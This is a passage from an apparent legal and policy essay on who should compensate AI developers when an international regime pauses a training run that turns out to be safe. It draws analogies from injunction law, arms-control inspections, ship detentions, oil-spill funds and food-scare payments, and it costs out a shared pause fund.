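An international AI authority would almost certainly be excused under the English approach, because it would perform a public function with money assigned by its members. The exemption is not limited to British bodies. In 2009 the Court of Appeal agreed that the US Securities and Exchange Commission could freeze a suspected fraudster's assets without an undertaking. Under the draft treaties, the question might never reach a judge, because the authority could order a pause itself. The FSA had a similar power over firms it had authorised, and Mance thought it would be odd to make the regulator pay only when it had to go to court. At most, the authority might have to reimburse a cloud company for the cost of identifying and isolating the machines used in the halted run.

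A complaining state is harder to classify, because it may sincerely fear a dangerous model and also want its own laboratories to catch up. Wilberforce's objection applies directly to such a state, which would keep the benefit of the pause even if the suspicion proved false. But Wilberforce dissented, and the majority excused a government that stood to save money. Goff's test, which depends on the function performed, would probably excuse any state that presented its request as a matter of public safety. A treaty could instead require a promise to pay whenever the state or its companies stood to gain.

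A rival company that asks for the pause in its own name counts as a private claimant. The distinction is less clear if the company can send a report and leave the authority to act, since the authority is then the requester. English law dealt with a similar problem in relator actions, in which a private person who wanted to enforce a public right could ask the Attorney General to lend his name to the case. Diplock said that these actions should carry the usual undertaking. By analogy, a laboratory that persuaded the authority to halt a competitor could still have to promise to pay damages. The analogy fails if the law obliges laboratories to report dangers they discover, because Mance's argument for requiring undertakings from private claimants depends on their having chosen to act.

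### Paying without a promise

Some legal systems make the requester liable automatically. Under section 945 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, a party that obtains an interim order must pay for the damage its enforcement causes if the order proves to have been unjustified from the outset. The restrained party need not prove carelessness, and the court need not have required a promise to pay. Liability depends on whether the requester was entitled to the order, not on how convincing its evidence looked at the time. This is close to the outcome test, but the words "from the outset" exclude an order that was justified at first and later became unnecessary. A developer that repaired its model during the pause would therefore have to prove that the model had been safe before the repair.

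German law also makes the requester pay if the court lifts the order because the requester missed a deadline for starting the main case. An AI regime could adapt this rule by making a rival liable if it failed to hand over its test software within, for example, ten days. Liability would then not depend on whether the danger was real.

European Union law is less strict. Under Article 9(7) of the 2004 Enforcement Directive, which covers patents and other intellectual property, national courts must have the power to award "appropriate compensation" to a restrained party that asks for it. This applies when a court revokes an interim measure, when the measure lapses because of something the requester did or failed to do, or when a court later finds no infringement or threat of one.

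The EU's Court of Justice held in *Bayer v Richter* (2019) that a competitor is not automatically entitled to this compensation when the patent is later declared invalid. Bayer had used such a patent to keep two competitors' contraceptives off the Hungarian market. Hungarian law denied compensation to anyone who had failed to take reasonable steps to avoid a loss, and the competitors had launched their products despite Bayer's patent claim. The court said national judges must examine all the circumstances, including whether the patent owner abused the procedure. It was concerned that automatic liability would discourage patent owners from protecting their rights.

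In *Mylan v Gilead* (2024), the same court allowed Finland to keep a no-fault rule. Gilead had used a certificate extending its patent protection to stop Mylan from selling a generic HIV drug, but a Finnish court later held the certificate invalid. The judges accepted that a country may make the requester pay regardless of fault if its courts can adjust the amount, for example when the restrained party contributed to its own loss. EU countries can therefore choose between no-fault liability and a rule that depends more on how both sides behaved.

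Arbitration may offer a better model for states that do not want to submit to each other's courts. Article 17G was added in 2006 to the Model Law on arbitration, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) publishes for countries to adopt. Under this article, a party that requests an interim measure must pay the costs and damages the measure causes to any other party if the arbitrators later decide that, "in the circumstances", they should not have granted it. The requesting party is liable even if it was not at fault and never promised to pay, and the arbitrators can award the money before the case ends. It is less clear whether "the circumstances" means what the arbitrators knew when they ordered the measure or what they learned afterwards. For an unconfirmed pause, the first reading amounts to the reasonableness test and the second to the outcome test.

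Article 17G has no exemption for governments, so a state that requested a measure in arbitration would be liable on the same terms as a company. It protects only the parties to the arbitration, and the draft treaties leave disputes to states, so a developer could not use it unless its government brought the claim on its behalf.

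## What do treaties do about unfounded requests and unjustified detentions?

Several treaties set rules for unfounded requests and unjustified detentions, and the rules differ sharply by subject. In arms control, a state that requests an inspection in good faith but is wrong owes nothing, and one that abuses the right risks little more than having to pay for the inspection. At sea, a state that wrongly delays a foreign ship must pay for the loss. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states, can order a state to stop an activity before it rules on the case, and it normally doesn't require the state that requested the order to provide security.

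### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans states from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit the plants that governments declare. Under the convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member state can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, and the suspected state has no right to refuse.

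The requesting state must supply the information behind its suspicion and "refrain from unfounded inspection requests". The detailed rules, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, require the request to identify the site, the treaty provision the other state may have broken, and the nature and circumstances of the suspected breach. A pause regime with the same requirement would reject a request based only on a rumour, like the one in the earlier example.

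The OPCW's Executive Council can block a request that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. It must do so within 12 hours, and three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, must agree. A request therefore goes ahead if eleven members don't vote to block it. The two states in the dispute cannot vote, and if both sit on the Council, they count towards the eleven. The Council cannot find out in 12 hours whether a suspicion is true, so it can stop only requests whose flaws are obvious from the request itself.

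After the inspection, the Council reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether the requesting state abused its right to request one. If so, it must "examine whether the requesting State Party should bear any of the financial implications" of the inspection, but it may still charge nothing. Although states must avoid "unfounded" requests, they can be charged only for "abuse", so a state that made a careless but sincere request could breach the treaty without having to pay.

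The article does not define "financial implications". A lawyer might stretch the phrase to cover a factory's lost production, but the article gives the factory's owner no claim, and the more natural reading is that the requester would reimburse the OPCW. The OPCW could need the money. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a fictional inspection that the organisers of a 2002 expert workshop wrote. In it, the OPCW had to send thirty people, had no budget set aside for them, and had to cut its routine inspections to pay for the trip.

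Negotiators had less reason to worry about the factory because an inspection does not shut it. Inspectors who watch the exits may not unreasonably delay the site's normal operation. The inspected state must give access within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country, and the inspection then lasts at most 84 hours unless that state agrees to an extension, so without one the whole visit ends within eight days. The owner's greater fear is that inspectors will learn its secrets. The rules try to prevent this by letting the inspected state cover equipment, log off computers and remove sensitive papers, provided that it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is hiding nothing illegal.

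A provisional pause differs here because the halt itself causes the loss. A regime could narrow the difference by inspecting while the run continues and ordering a halt only if the inspectors find something or the developer obstructs them. Each day of inspection without a halt would save the developer in the standard example $2.4 million, but the regime would have to accept the risk that the model became dangerous during those days.

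### The test-ban treaty's penalties

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions and lets member states request inspections of one another. Its negotiators argued for years about whether these inspections should need approval. Some wanted a "red light" system, in which every inspection would proceed unless the Executive Council stopped it, as with chemical weapons. Others wanted a "green light" system, in which no inspection could begin until the Council approved it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, an article-by-article analysis of the treaty, the negotiators agreed to require 30 votes in favour within 96 hours of the request.

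A request needs 30 votes on the 51-seat Council, so 22 members can defeat it by not voting. The treaty's Director-General asks the suspected state for an explanation, which it must give within 72 hours, and the Council can consider the answer before it votes. A developer would value that chance to reply. But the 30-vote requirement suits a body that expects to act rarely. Designers who considered missed dangers much worse than needless pauses would choose a red light, under which a request proceeds unless the Council votes to stop it.

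Under paragraph 67 of Article IV, if the Council refuses a request or ends an inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting state pay for the preparations made by the treaty's staff. It can also suspend that state's right to request inspections or to sit on the Council, for a period the Council chooses. The Council can take other measures too, and it can act without asking the full membership.

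Paragraph 67 does not apply when a completed inspection finds nothing. The Council must still review whether the requester abused its right to request an inspection, but any further measures then fall under the treaty's general article on compliance. A state that lied throughout could therefore escape paragraph 67's penalties if the lie was discovered only after the inspection ended.

Losing a right may hurt a government more than paying a bill. A rich state might barely notice the cost of preparations, but if it lost the power to demand inspections, it would need an ally to request the next one for it. The same penalty could work on a laboratory that had sent an AI regime false logs about a competitor, but the regime would then have to decide whether to ignore that laboratory's next warning, which might be true. Suspending a member's seat would hardly work on the two-member Council that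 Scher and colleagues propose, because if the United States lost its seat, China would decide alone.

### Why an unused penalty proves little

No government has paid under either clause. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run it, shows in its copy of the text that all 44 listed states must ratify it first and that several, including the United States and China, have not. Inspectors have only rehearsed the inspection procedure. The Open Nuclear Network (2024) reports that they would rehearse it again in 2025, and that the provisions for consulting a suspected state had received far less attention than the procedure.

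The chemical weapons rules apply, but no challenge inspection is publicly known to have taken place. Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* urged the United States to make the first request in 2020, when the right to request one had existed for more than twenty years.

The absence of frivolous requests may not show that the abuse clause works, because nobody has made a serious request either. Tucker notes that in the treaty's first five years the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it and Cuba accused the United States, yet neither asked for an inspection. Greengarden cites researchers who documented at least 336 chemical attacks in Syria's civil war. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France responded to one of them by firing missiles at three suspected sites, including a research centre where OPCW inspectors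 had found nothing wrong five months earlier.

Greengarden discusses several reasons a state might not request an inspection. The accused state might demand an inspection in return, and the accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources. Inspectors might also find nothing, which would let a guilty government claim that they had cleared it. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust every form of consultation before it requests an inspection, while the European Union considers consultation optional. Greengarden does not list the possibility of being billed for an abusive request among the reasons. This is only weak evidence that the bill matters little, because a government with so many other reasons not to make a request would never have considered the cost.

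To learn whether the clause deters bad requests, someone would have to compare the number of requests states made with and without it, or before and after a change in the penalty. Neither comparison is possible because no state has ever made a request. The lack of requests is consistent with the clause deterring only abuse, deterring honest accusers as well, or having no effect. It is also unknown whether the Council would have charged a state for an abusive request, since it has never had to vote on one.

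The reasons Greengarden lists would also apply to an AI agreement. A government that suspects a foreign laboratory of a dangerous run may know about it only from a spy or an intercepted message. It may also have large training runs of its own that the other side could ask the regime to halt.

### Ships held in port

Under shipping law, states have been acting on suspicion for much longer. When a foreign ship enters a port, local inspectors may board it and hold it there if they believe it is unsafe or likely to pollute. Each day of detention costs the owner money, and inspectors often decide within hours from outward signs, such as a corroded hull or a crew that cannot launch the lifeboats.

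The two main conventions, MARPOL (on pollution from ships) and the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), have nearly identical rules on mistakes. Article 7 of MARPOL and regulation 19 of SOLAS's first chapter require inspectors to make all possible efforts to avoid unduly detaining or delaying a ship. A ship that they do unduly detain or delay "shall be entitled to compensation for any loss or damage suffered". Neither rule caps the compensation or limits it to the cost of the inspection, so an owner can claim the hire that the ship would have earned.

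Compensation then depends on the word "unduly", which neither convention defines. Britain's Merchant Shipping Act 1995 sets a narrow test, under which an arbitrator awards compensation only if the inspector's concern turns out to be invalid and the inspector also had no reasonable grounds for it. European Union law puts the burden of proving an undue detention on the owner or operator. Under rules like these, a developer halted because of a rival's faulty test would lose its claim, since the officials had good reason to believe the logs.

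MARPOL also covers detentions that begin with someone else's report. Under Article 6, a state can ask another to inspect a ship on its next visit to port if it sends sufficient evidence of an illegal discharge, and the duty to compensate in Article 7 extends to these inspections. Article 7 does not specify who pays, but the obvious party for the owner to pursue is the state that detained the ship. The owner would have no claim under the convention against the state or crew member who made the report, whereas an injunction bond makes the requester pay.

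A port inspector can usually determine whether a ship is safe by measuring the hull or testing the pump, and the owner can end the detention by making repairs. Reviewers of a half-trained model may have no equivalent test. But lost time can be priced similarly in both cases, because ships and computers both have rental markets.

### Three different tests in the law of the sea

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) sets different tests for compensation depending on the kind of interference with a ship. Under Article 106, a state that seizes a ship on suspicion of piracy is liable if it acted "without adequate grounds", which is a reasonableness test. Under Article 232, a state that enforces pollution rules against a foreign ship is liable if its measures were unlawful or went beyond what was reasonably required "in the light of available information". That wording combines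 the procedural test with the reasonableness test and rules out judging officials by what they learned later.

Article 110 is stricter. It lets a warship stop and board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect, for example, piracy or slave trading. If the suspicion proves unfounded, the ship must receive compensation for any loss, as long as it "has not committed any act justifying" the suspicion. The warship's state pays even if the captain had good reason to board. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted an earlier version of the rule in the 1950s, called this a severe penalty and defended it as a way to prevent abuse of the right to board.

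The exception for a ship that brought suspicion on itself would be useful in an AI agreement. A developer whose staff had deleted test logs would get nothing, even if reviewers later cleared the model. The developer in the earlier hypothetical would be paid, because the alarming behaviour came from the rival's software. A case would be harder if the model behaved strangely because of an innocent error in the developer's own code, since a tribunal would have to decide whether the developer had "committed" anything.

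States accepted a no-fault rule for boardings partly because boardings are usually short and cheap. Checking a ship's papers may take a few hours. States might not have accepted the rule if each mistaken boarding had cost $72 million.

### The *Saiga* and the *Norstar*

Two cases before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea give an idea of what owners recover. In October 1997 Guinean customs boats chased and fired on the *Saiga*, a small tanker that had been selling fuel to fishing boats off the Guinean coast, and arrested it outside Guinea's waters. Guinea took the ship to port, removed its cargo and prosecuted its captain. It released the ship four months later. In *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* (1999) the tribunal held that Guinea could not apply its customs law in that part of the sea, that the chase was illegal and that the force was excessive. It awarded $2,123,357 plus interest for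 losses including repairs, lost hire, the cargo, and the detention and injury of people on board.

The *Norstar*, a tanker registered in Panama, sold fuel to yachts on the high seas. In 1998 an Italian prosecutor who suspected smuggling and tax evasion ordered its seizure, and Spain carried out the order in Palma de Mallorca. Italian courts later acquitted everyone involved, but nobody collected the ship, and it rotted in the bay until the port authority sold it for scrap. Panama claimed about $27 million. In 2019 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea awarded $285,000 plus interest for the loss of the ship, about 1 per cent of the claim. It awarded nothing for lost profits because Panama had not proved them, and it did not hold Italy responsible for damage after March 2003, when the owner learned that an Italian court had released the ship.

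Panama had to prove the elderly tanker's value and lost earnings, and it received less than it claimed mostly because its figures did not convince the judges. If the 2003 cut-off were applied to training runs, a developer that could have resumed from a saved checkpoint but did not would probably lose its claim for the period after the regime lifted the pause.

The *Norstar* case is the more useful of the two on who pays. Spain's police held the ship, but the tribunal treated Italy as responsible because Italy had ordered the seizure and Spain was only assisting. By the same reasoning, if a government halted a data centre on its territory at another government's request, the requesting government could be the one to owe compensation.

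Both ships had sold the fuel, so neither case involved a false alarm in the usual sense. The dispute was over whether the coastal state had any right to punish them for it. The tribunal ordered payment because Guinea and Italy had broken international law, so the cases illustrate the procedural test. They don't settle how a court would apply the stricter rule in Article 110 to a lawful boarding on a suspicion that proved false. The owners waited less than two years for an award in the *Saiga* case and more than twenty in the *Norstar* case.

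### The bridge over the Great Belt

A state that sues another before the ICJ can ask for provisional measures, which are orders that, like interim injunctions, protect its rights until the judgment. The Court grants them only if the rights at stake would otherwise be likely to suffer irreparable harm before the case ends.

The Court's Statute does not mention security, and the Court has not routinely required it. One likely reason is that a state, unlike a small company, will still exist when the case is over. Many requests also concern lives or territory, and a poor country might be unable to protect either if it first had to promise a large sum. The Court could not easily collect the money either, since it has no enforcement officers. Lawyers disagreed for decades even about whether its provisional measures were binding, until the Court ruled in 2001 that they were.

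Denmark nevertheless asked for such a promise in the International Court of Justice case *Passage through the Great Belt (Finland v. Denmark)* (1991). In the late 1980s it had begun building a fixed link across the Great Belt, a strait between the Baltic and the open sea. The link included a road bridge with 65 metres of clearance, too low for some of the drill ships and oil rigs built in Finnish shipyards. Finland claimed a right of free passage for these vessels and asked the Court to stop the work that would block them. Denmark asked the Court to refuse. If the Court did stop the work, Denmark wanted Finland to promise to pay "any and all losses" the order caused, should Finland lose the case. English law calls this kind of promise an undertaking in damages.

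The Court never ruled on that request. Denmark had stated that nothing would physically obstruct the strait before the end of 1994, and the judges expected to finish the case by then. They unanimously found that no provisional measures were needed, so there were no resulting losses to compensate. Finland also said that its shipyards were already losing orders because customers knew about the bridge. The Court replied that Finland had produced no invitation to tender for a rig that would need to leave the Baltic after 1994, and had not shown that the bridge caused the fall in orders.

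The judges left each side to act at its own risk. Denmark had argued that if Finland won, it should receive only money, because removing a bridge would be too expensive. The Court said that it might still order a state to modify or dismantle such works. Knowing this, Denmark could decide whether to delay construction, and Finland could decide whether to look for other ways of getting its rigs out. The case ended without a judgment. An order of the International Court of Justice (1992) records that the two governments settled on 3 September 1992 and that Finland withdrew its claim. Denmark reportedly paid Finland 90 million kroner, although it had asked the Court to consider a payment from Finland to Denmark.

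The own-risk approach would suit an AI regime only in mild cases, because a dangerous model might do its damage before any reviewer ordered the developer to delete it. A bridge, by contrast, harms nobody until it is high enough to stop a rig, and engineers can take it down. But Denmark's assurance is worth copying. If a developer could show that its run would not reach a worrying scale for another three weeks, and promised to stop there if the review was still open, reviewers could examine the evidence without halting anything, and there would be no loss to compensate.

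### What an AI treaty would have to choose

Negotiators of an AI agreement would have to decide whether compensation depends on fault. The arms control treaties penalise only abuse, which probably means something close to bad faith. Under that standard, developers would bear the loss from nearly every unconfirmed pause. The warship rule would compensate nearly every developer that had done nothing suspicious. The British shipping rule falls between these and would cost a careful regime very little. The choice depends partly on how often the regime expects to be wrong. A no-fault rule is affordable for warships that board few innocent ships, but under such a rule the very cautious regime described earlier would owe about $7.1 billion for its ninety-nine needless pauses, at $72 million each.

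A treaty would also have to specify what the payment covers. The arms control clauses would at most reimburse the inspecting organisation. If thirty reviewers, each costing $2,000 a day, worked on the case for all thirty days of the standard example, their bill would be $1.8 million, or 2.5 per cent of the developer's net loss. A requester that gained from a competitor's delay might willingly pay that much for a false report. The shipping rules cover the private loss, which makes the threat serious, but Panama's claim shows that an unproven estimate of that loss can far exceed the award. A treaty could charge an abusive requester for the review and cover the developer's loss from a common fund.

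The articles of the Law of the Sea Convention differ on who can claim compensation. Under Article 106, the seizing state is liable to the state where the ship is registered. Article 110 gives compensation to the ship, and Article 232 requires states to let claimants sue in their courts. In practice, both tribunal cases depended on a government's willingness to sue. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, where the *Saiga* was registered, brought the claim for the ship's Cypriot owner, Scottish manager, Swiss charterer and Ukrainian captain. The tribunal allowed this because it treated the ship, its cargo and everyone on board as a single unit.

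That solution would help with frontier training, where the developer, the cloud company, the investors and the data centre may all be in different countries. The state that reported a run under the draft treaties could act for everyone who lost money when the run stopped. But a government can decline to bring a claim, settle it for a small sum in exchange for something else, or keep the proceeds. It also has no reason to bring one if it asked for the pause itself. An American developer whose run was paused at the US government's request would have no state to bring its claim, and could recover its loss only if it had a right to sue in court, like the one in Article 232.

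## Could a common fund pay instead of the requester?

Developers could pay into a common fund that compensates those that lose money in an unconfirmed pause. An honest requester would then owe nothing for being wrong, and the developer would not need to prove that anyone was at fault. The oil industry already finances a similar fund for tanker spills, but it pays people harmed by the industry, while this fund would pay the industry's own members. Governments have also paid businesses hurt by mistaken health warnings, though these payments were one-off and covered only part of the loss.

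### How the oil funds work

When a tanker spills oil, its owner pays first, whether or not anyone was careless, up to a limit that depends on the size of the ship. If that does not cover the damage, victims can claim from the 1992 Fund, part of the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) in London. The money comes from anyone, mostly refiners, who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a calendar year (IOPC Funds, 2025). Each pays in proportion to the oil it receives, and the Fund asks for more after a large spill and less in quiet years. The present treaties took effect in May 1996 and grew out of an older pair from 1969 and 1971 (IOPC Funds, *Explanatory Note*, 2025).

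The treaties state their limits in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit based on several currencies and worth about $1.37 in 2020. The owner of a 50,000-ton tanker owes at most 32.9 million SDR, or about $45 million (IOPC Funds, 2020). The ports' association IAPH puts the total available for one spill, including the owner's share, at 203 million SDR, or about $277 million. The Fund would therefore pay up to $232 million. The total rises to 300.74 million SDR if three contributing states together receive more than 600 million tonnes of oil a year.

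Claimants have to prove their losses. A working paper by IOPC Funds requires a link between the contamination and the loss, a loss that can be measured in money, and proof of the amount. The IOPC Funds' *Claims Information Pack* adds that a claim qualifies only to the extent that the claimant has demonstrated the loss. A developer could meet this standard far more easily for idle chips than for a lost lead over its rivals.

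If the proven claims from a spill exceed the limit, every claimant receives the same proportion of its loss. When the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in November 2002, about €171.5 million was available for claims that governments expected to reach about €1 billion. The Fund at first paid claimants only 15 per cent of their proven losses, because paying the earliest claimants in full would have left too little for the rest. States then created an optional third layer, which raises the limit to 750 million SDR for spills in the countries that join it.

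### The nuclear alternative

States supply the shared money under the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, adopted in 1997 and in force since 2015. The country where a nuclear accident happens must first make 300 million SDR available. If that is not enough, all members, including that country, contribute, mostly according to the capacity of their reactors and partly according to their shares of the United Nations budget. Half of this shared money is reserved for damage outside that country. No accident has yet triggered a payment.

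A government can require its industry to cover its contribution to a common fund. A 2007 US law, for example, would collect the country's contribution from companies that supply nuclear equipment. An AI treaty could likewise let each state decide whether taxpayers or developers should pay.

State funding would bring in money from countries that have no frontier laboratories but would benefit if a pause prevented a disaster. It would also be less certain, because a government can delay a payment, or withhold it during a dispute, more easily than a refiner can refuse a levy that its national law enforces. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, most of the money would presumably come from the United States and China, so a quarrel between them could leave developers unpaid.

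### Why the comparison is imperfect

Oil spill victims are mostly outsiders to the oil trade, such as fishermen, hotel owners and the coastal authorities that clean the beaches. The industry pays them because it earns money from an activity that sometimes injures them. A developer whose training run is halted, by contrast, itself earns money from the risky activity. It resembles a tanker owner when inspectors wrongly hold its ship in port, and the oil funds pay that owner nothing for the delay.

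The gap is narrower in two respects. The IOPC Funds' *Claims Information Pack* allows payment for lost earnings to a fisherman whose nets are clean but who cannot fish because oil has polluted the area. The conventions also cover reasonable measures to prevent pollution when there is a grave and imminent threat, so a tugboat company can be paid for its response even if no oil escapes.

Still, the fisherman lost his income because of a real spill, and the tugboat company was hired to help. Neither case shows that an industry would agree to compensate one of its members for being under suspicion. A better test is what governments did after health warnings hurt producers of safe food.

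### The cranberry payments of 1960

On 9 November 1959, seventeen days before Thanksgiving, the US health secretary, Arthur Flemming, announced that growers in Oregon and Washington had used a weedkiller that caused cancer in laboratory animals. Farrimond (2011), in *Cranberry Marketing Order Volume Regulation*, explains that treated berries had already reached the market and nobody could tell them from the rest, so the public suspected all cranberries. By the middle of the month, according to Little on the History Channel's website, sales were 63 per cent lower than a year earlier for fresh cranberries and 73 per cent lower for canned ones. Tests later found residue in fewer than 0.3 per cent of the berries sampled.

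On 1 May 1960, just under six months after the warning, the government ordered payments to growers. TIME's *BUREAUCRACY* reported that the government had promised $10 million for unsold, uncontaminated stocks, after the alarm left growers with 66 per cent of the crop. Little puts the amount spent at over $8 million. A House Committee on Appropriations hearing that March also considered indemnities for producers of caponettes, chickens fattened with a hormone.

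It is hard to say what share of the loss the government covered. An encyclopedia article, *Cranberry scare of 1959*, puts the total loss at over $40 million, which would make the payment about a fifth of it. It also dates the payment to 1962, two years after the order, so some growers may have waited much longer than six months. Neither the total nor the date is well documented.

Some berries did carry the weedkiller, as Flemming warned, but the warning hurt many growers who had never used it. An AI regime would face the same situation if it halted a whole class of runs because of one model. The cranberry rule suggests paying the developers whose runs turn out to be safe and refusing the one whose model caused the alarm.

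### The cucumbers of 2011

In May 2011 an outbreak of *E. coli*, a gut bacterium with some deadly strains, began killing people in northern Germany, and more than fifty eventually died. Hamburg's health officials announced that they had found harmful *E. coli* on Spanish cucumbers and suspected that the cucumbers were the source. The bacteria on the cucumbers turned out to be a different strain, and investigators later traced the outbreak to sprouts grown from Egyptian fenugreek seeds. By then demand had collapsed and Russia had banned fresh vegetables from the EU. According to Food Safety News' *German Court* (2015), Spanish growers may have lost as much as $200 million a week.

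The EU took about three weeks to agree to pay. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 585/2011* (2011) let growers claim for cucumbers, tomatoes, lettuces and endives, sweet peppers and courgettes that they withdrew from the market, left unharvested or cut before they were ripe between 26 May and 30 June. The payments used standard rates, such as €24 per 100 kilograms of cucumbers withdrawn, so growers did not have to prove what their crop would have sold for. A grower who sold cucumbers at a very low price could not claim for the lost income. Applicants also had to declare that they had received no other public money or insurance payment for the same loss.

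Agence Europe's *E.coli* (2011) reported that the aid covered 50 per cent of losses, or 70 per cent for members of producer organisations, which are groups of growers who sell together. FDBusiness' *Increase of Support to EU Vegetables Sector After E-Coli Crisis* gives the same percentages but applies them to the usual June price of the withdrawn vegetables, which leaves out growers' losses on what they managed to sell. Food Safety News cites a World Health Organization estimate that farmers and industry lost $1.3 billion. If that is right, the aid covered only about a quarter of the total.

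The Commission first set aside €210 million. Requests exceeded that, and the regulation would have let it cut every payment by the same proportion, much as the oil funds do. Member states instead agreed to raise the budget to €227 million, of which Spain received €70.9 million. The Commission told governments to finish paying by 15 October, less than five months after the crisis began. Copa, which represents European farmers, welcomed the increase but kept asking for full compensation.

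Frunet, a Spanish company whose cucumbers Hamburg had named in its E. coli warning, also sued the city for €2.3 million. Hamburg said the warning had been "necessary and right" given what it knew at the time, as The Local's *Spanish sue Hamburg for E.coli cucumber warning* (2011) reported. In 2015 a Hamburg court held that the city should compensate Frunet, with the amount to be decided in a second phase. The city immediately said it would appeal, according to FreshPlaza's *City of Hamburg sentenced to pay damages*. About six years after the outbreak, Hamburg settled, paying a mid-six-figure sum in euros to Frunet and another to a second Spanish company. Frunet therefore recovered perhaps a fifth of its claim and had to pay most of the costs of the main proceedings.

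Other growers got nothing in court. Two German producers of rocket and other vegetables sued the federal authorities for advising people in northern Germany not to eat raw tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce. They lost and then withdrew their appeals, according to the BfR, the federal food-risk institute that had helped to issue the advice. The Berlin judges found the advice lawful because the outbreak was severe and the authorities had explained their uncertainty. Hamburg's case may have gone differently because the city had pointed to one country's cucumbers and named a supplier. In the United States, growers claimed $40 million after officials wrongly linked tomatoes to a salmonella outbreak in 2008, but a federal judge held that the government did not have to pay for sharing its best information.

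Whether producers were paid depended partly on their political support. Two future presidential candidates, Richard Nixon and John F. Kennedy, publicly consumed the cranberry growers' product, while the Chilean fruit growers had no such support in Washington and lost their suit. A standing fund would apply the same rules to small and foreign developers as to favoured national companies. It would also pay sooner than a court. Frunet waited about six years for its money through the courts, while most European growers waited a few months.

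### What a pause fund would cost

Suppose that a regime orders ten pauses a year, that half of them are unconfirmed, and that each causes the $72 million net loss in the standard example. The fund would then pay:

10 × 0.5 × $72 million = $360 million a year

A levy on the computing that developers use to train models could raise this money. If the covered developers ran two million accelerators all year, they would use about 17.5 billion accelerator-hours, and a levy of 2.1 cents an hour would cover the cost. That is less than 1 per cent of the assumed hourly price of $2.50. A developer running 100,000 accelerators all year would pay about $18 million. If the covered developers had only 500,000 accelerators between them, the levy would rise to 8.2 cents and the same developer would pay $72 million, as much as it would lose in one needless pause.

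A levy threshold like the oil funds' 150,000 tonnes would exempt universities and small companies. But training is harder to measure than oil. A refinery's oil arrives by ship at a known terminal, whereas a company like Anthropic runs training and customer requests on the same machines. If the levy applied only to training, developers would have a reason to label training as something else. A levy on all large-scale computing would avoid that problem, but it would make companies that never train a frontier model pay for pauses imposed on those that do.

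The yearly cost would also vary. If each of the ten pauses had an independent 50 per cent chance of being unconfirmed, eight or more would be unconfirmed in about one year in eighteen, and the fund would then owe at least $576 million. Such years would be more likely if the pauses were connected. For example, a faulty test used by several laboratories could halt all their runs in the same week, and the reviewers would then clear them all.

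A single long pause could also use up the fund's entire income for the year. At $2.4 million a day, halting the run in the standard example for 150 days would cost $360 million, which equals that income. If four ordinary pauses also went unconfirmed that year, claims would total $648 million. Under the oil funds' rule that every claimant receives the same proportion of its loss, each developer would get about 56 per cent, so one that had lost $72 million would receive $40 million.

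Limiting the payout for each pause would protect the other claimants. With a limit of $100 million, the fund would owe $388 million that year, only slightly more than it had collected. But the developer that the regime had hurt most, the one halted for 150 days, would bear the other $260 million of its loss itself.

The fund would also have to decide which losses to cover. If it paid for revenue permanently lost because a model was late, one claim of $1 billion would use up almost three years of levies. A standard rate for each accelerator-hour that the developer could not put to other use, similar to the rule for the EU's vegetable aid, would be more affordable. At half of the assumed hourly price, each pause in the standard example would cost the fund $36 million, and the yearly bill would fall to $180 million. The developer would still lose the other half, but it would no longer have to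 argue with the fund over the price of an hour.

### Objections to a fund

Because the contributors are also the likely claimants, the fund would be a way for firms to insure one another. If there were five developers of equal size, each equally likely to be halted, then over many years each would get back about what it paid in, minus the cost of running the fund. A company worth $2 trillion could absorb a $72 million loss without insurance, so it might see little point in joining.

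A smaller developer would benefit much more, because an unlucky pause could use up the money it needed to finish its model. Large companies would also gain if the regime paused them unequally, since they cannot know in advance which of them a faulty test will hit. A shared levy would answer Rehnquist's objection in *First English* to making a few people bear public burdens. Since pauses benefit the public as well as developers, states could pay part of the bill, as they do under the nuclear convention. It remains unclear whether insured developers would take less care.

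The more serious worry is that contributors would press the regime not to order pauses. If five developers contributed equally, each unconfirmed pause would cost every one of them $14.4 million, including those nobody suspected. With a shared complaint, the five could be powerful lobbyists. Unlike oil companies, which cannot reduce their levy by persuading an official that a spill did not happen, developers might reduce theirs by persuading an official not to order a pause. They would also save money each time a review confirmed the danger, so they could press reviewers to confirm it.

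Even without a fund, developers would lobby against pauses. The halted company would fight harder to avoid losing $72 million than to avoid losing $14.4 million. Its competitors would have mixed interests, since a month's delay to a rival might be worth far more to them than their share of the payment. The regime could weaken the remaining pressure by fixing the levy for several years at a time, so that an extra pause didn't raise anyone's next bill, and by keeping the people who run the fund out of decisions about pauses. But a fixed levy makes the fund more likely to run short, and someone must then bear the shortfall. Leaving part of it with the halted developer seems better than giving the whole industry a reason to oppose the next pause.

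With a fund, requesters would also not have to pay for all the losses they cause. A laboratory that sent false logs about a competitor would gain from the halt and owe only its share of the levy. In the five-company example, it would pay $14.4 million towards a $72 million loss that it had caused, which could be less than it gained. An employee or a state that sent a careless report would pay nothing.

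One possible reply comes from the oil treaties. Once the 1992 Fund has paid a victim, it takes over the victim's right to sue anyone else responsible for the damage. A pause fund could likewise compensate the developer promptly and then sue a requester that had invented its evidence. A permanent fund could also spend years suing a foreign company, which a small developer might not be able to afford. The fund would still have to prove that the requester lied, and a rival's deliberately rigged test software might look exactly like an honest mistake.

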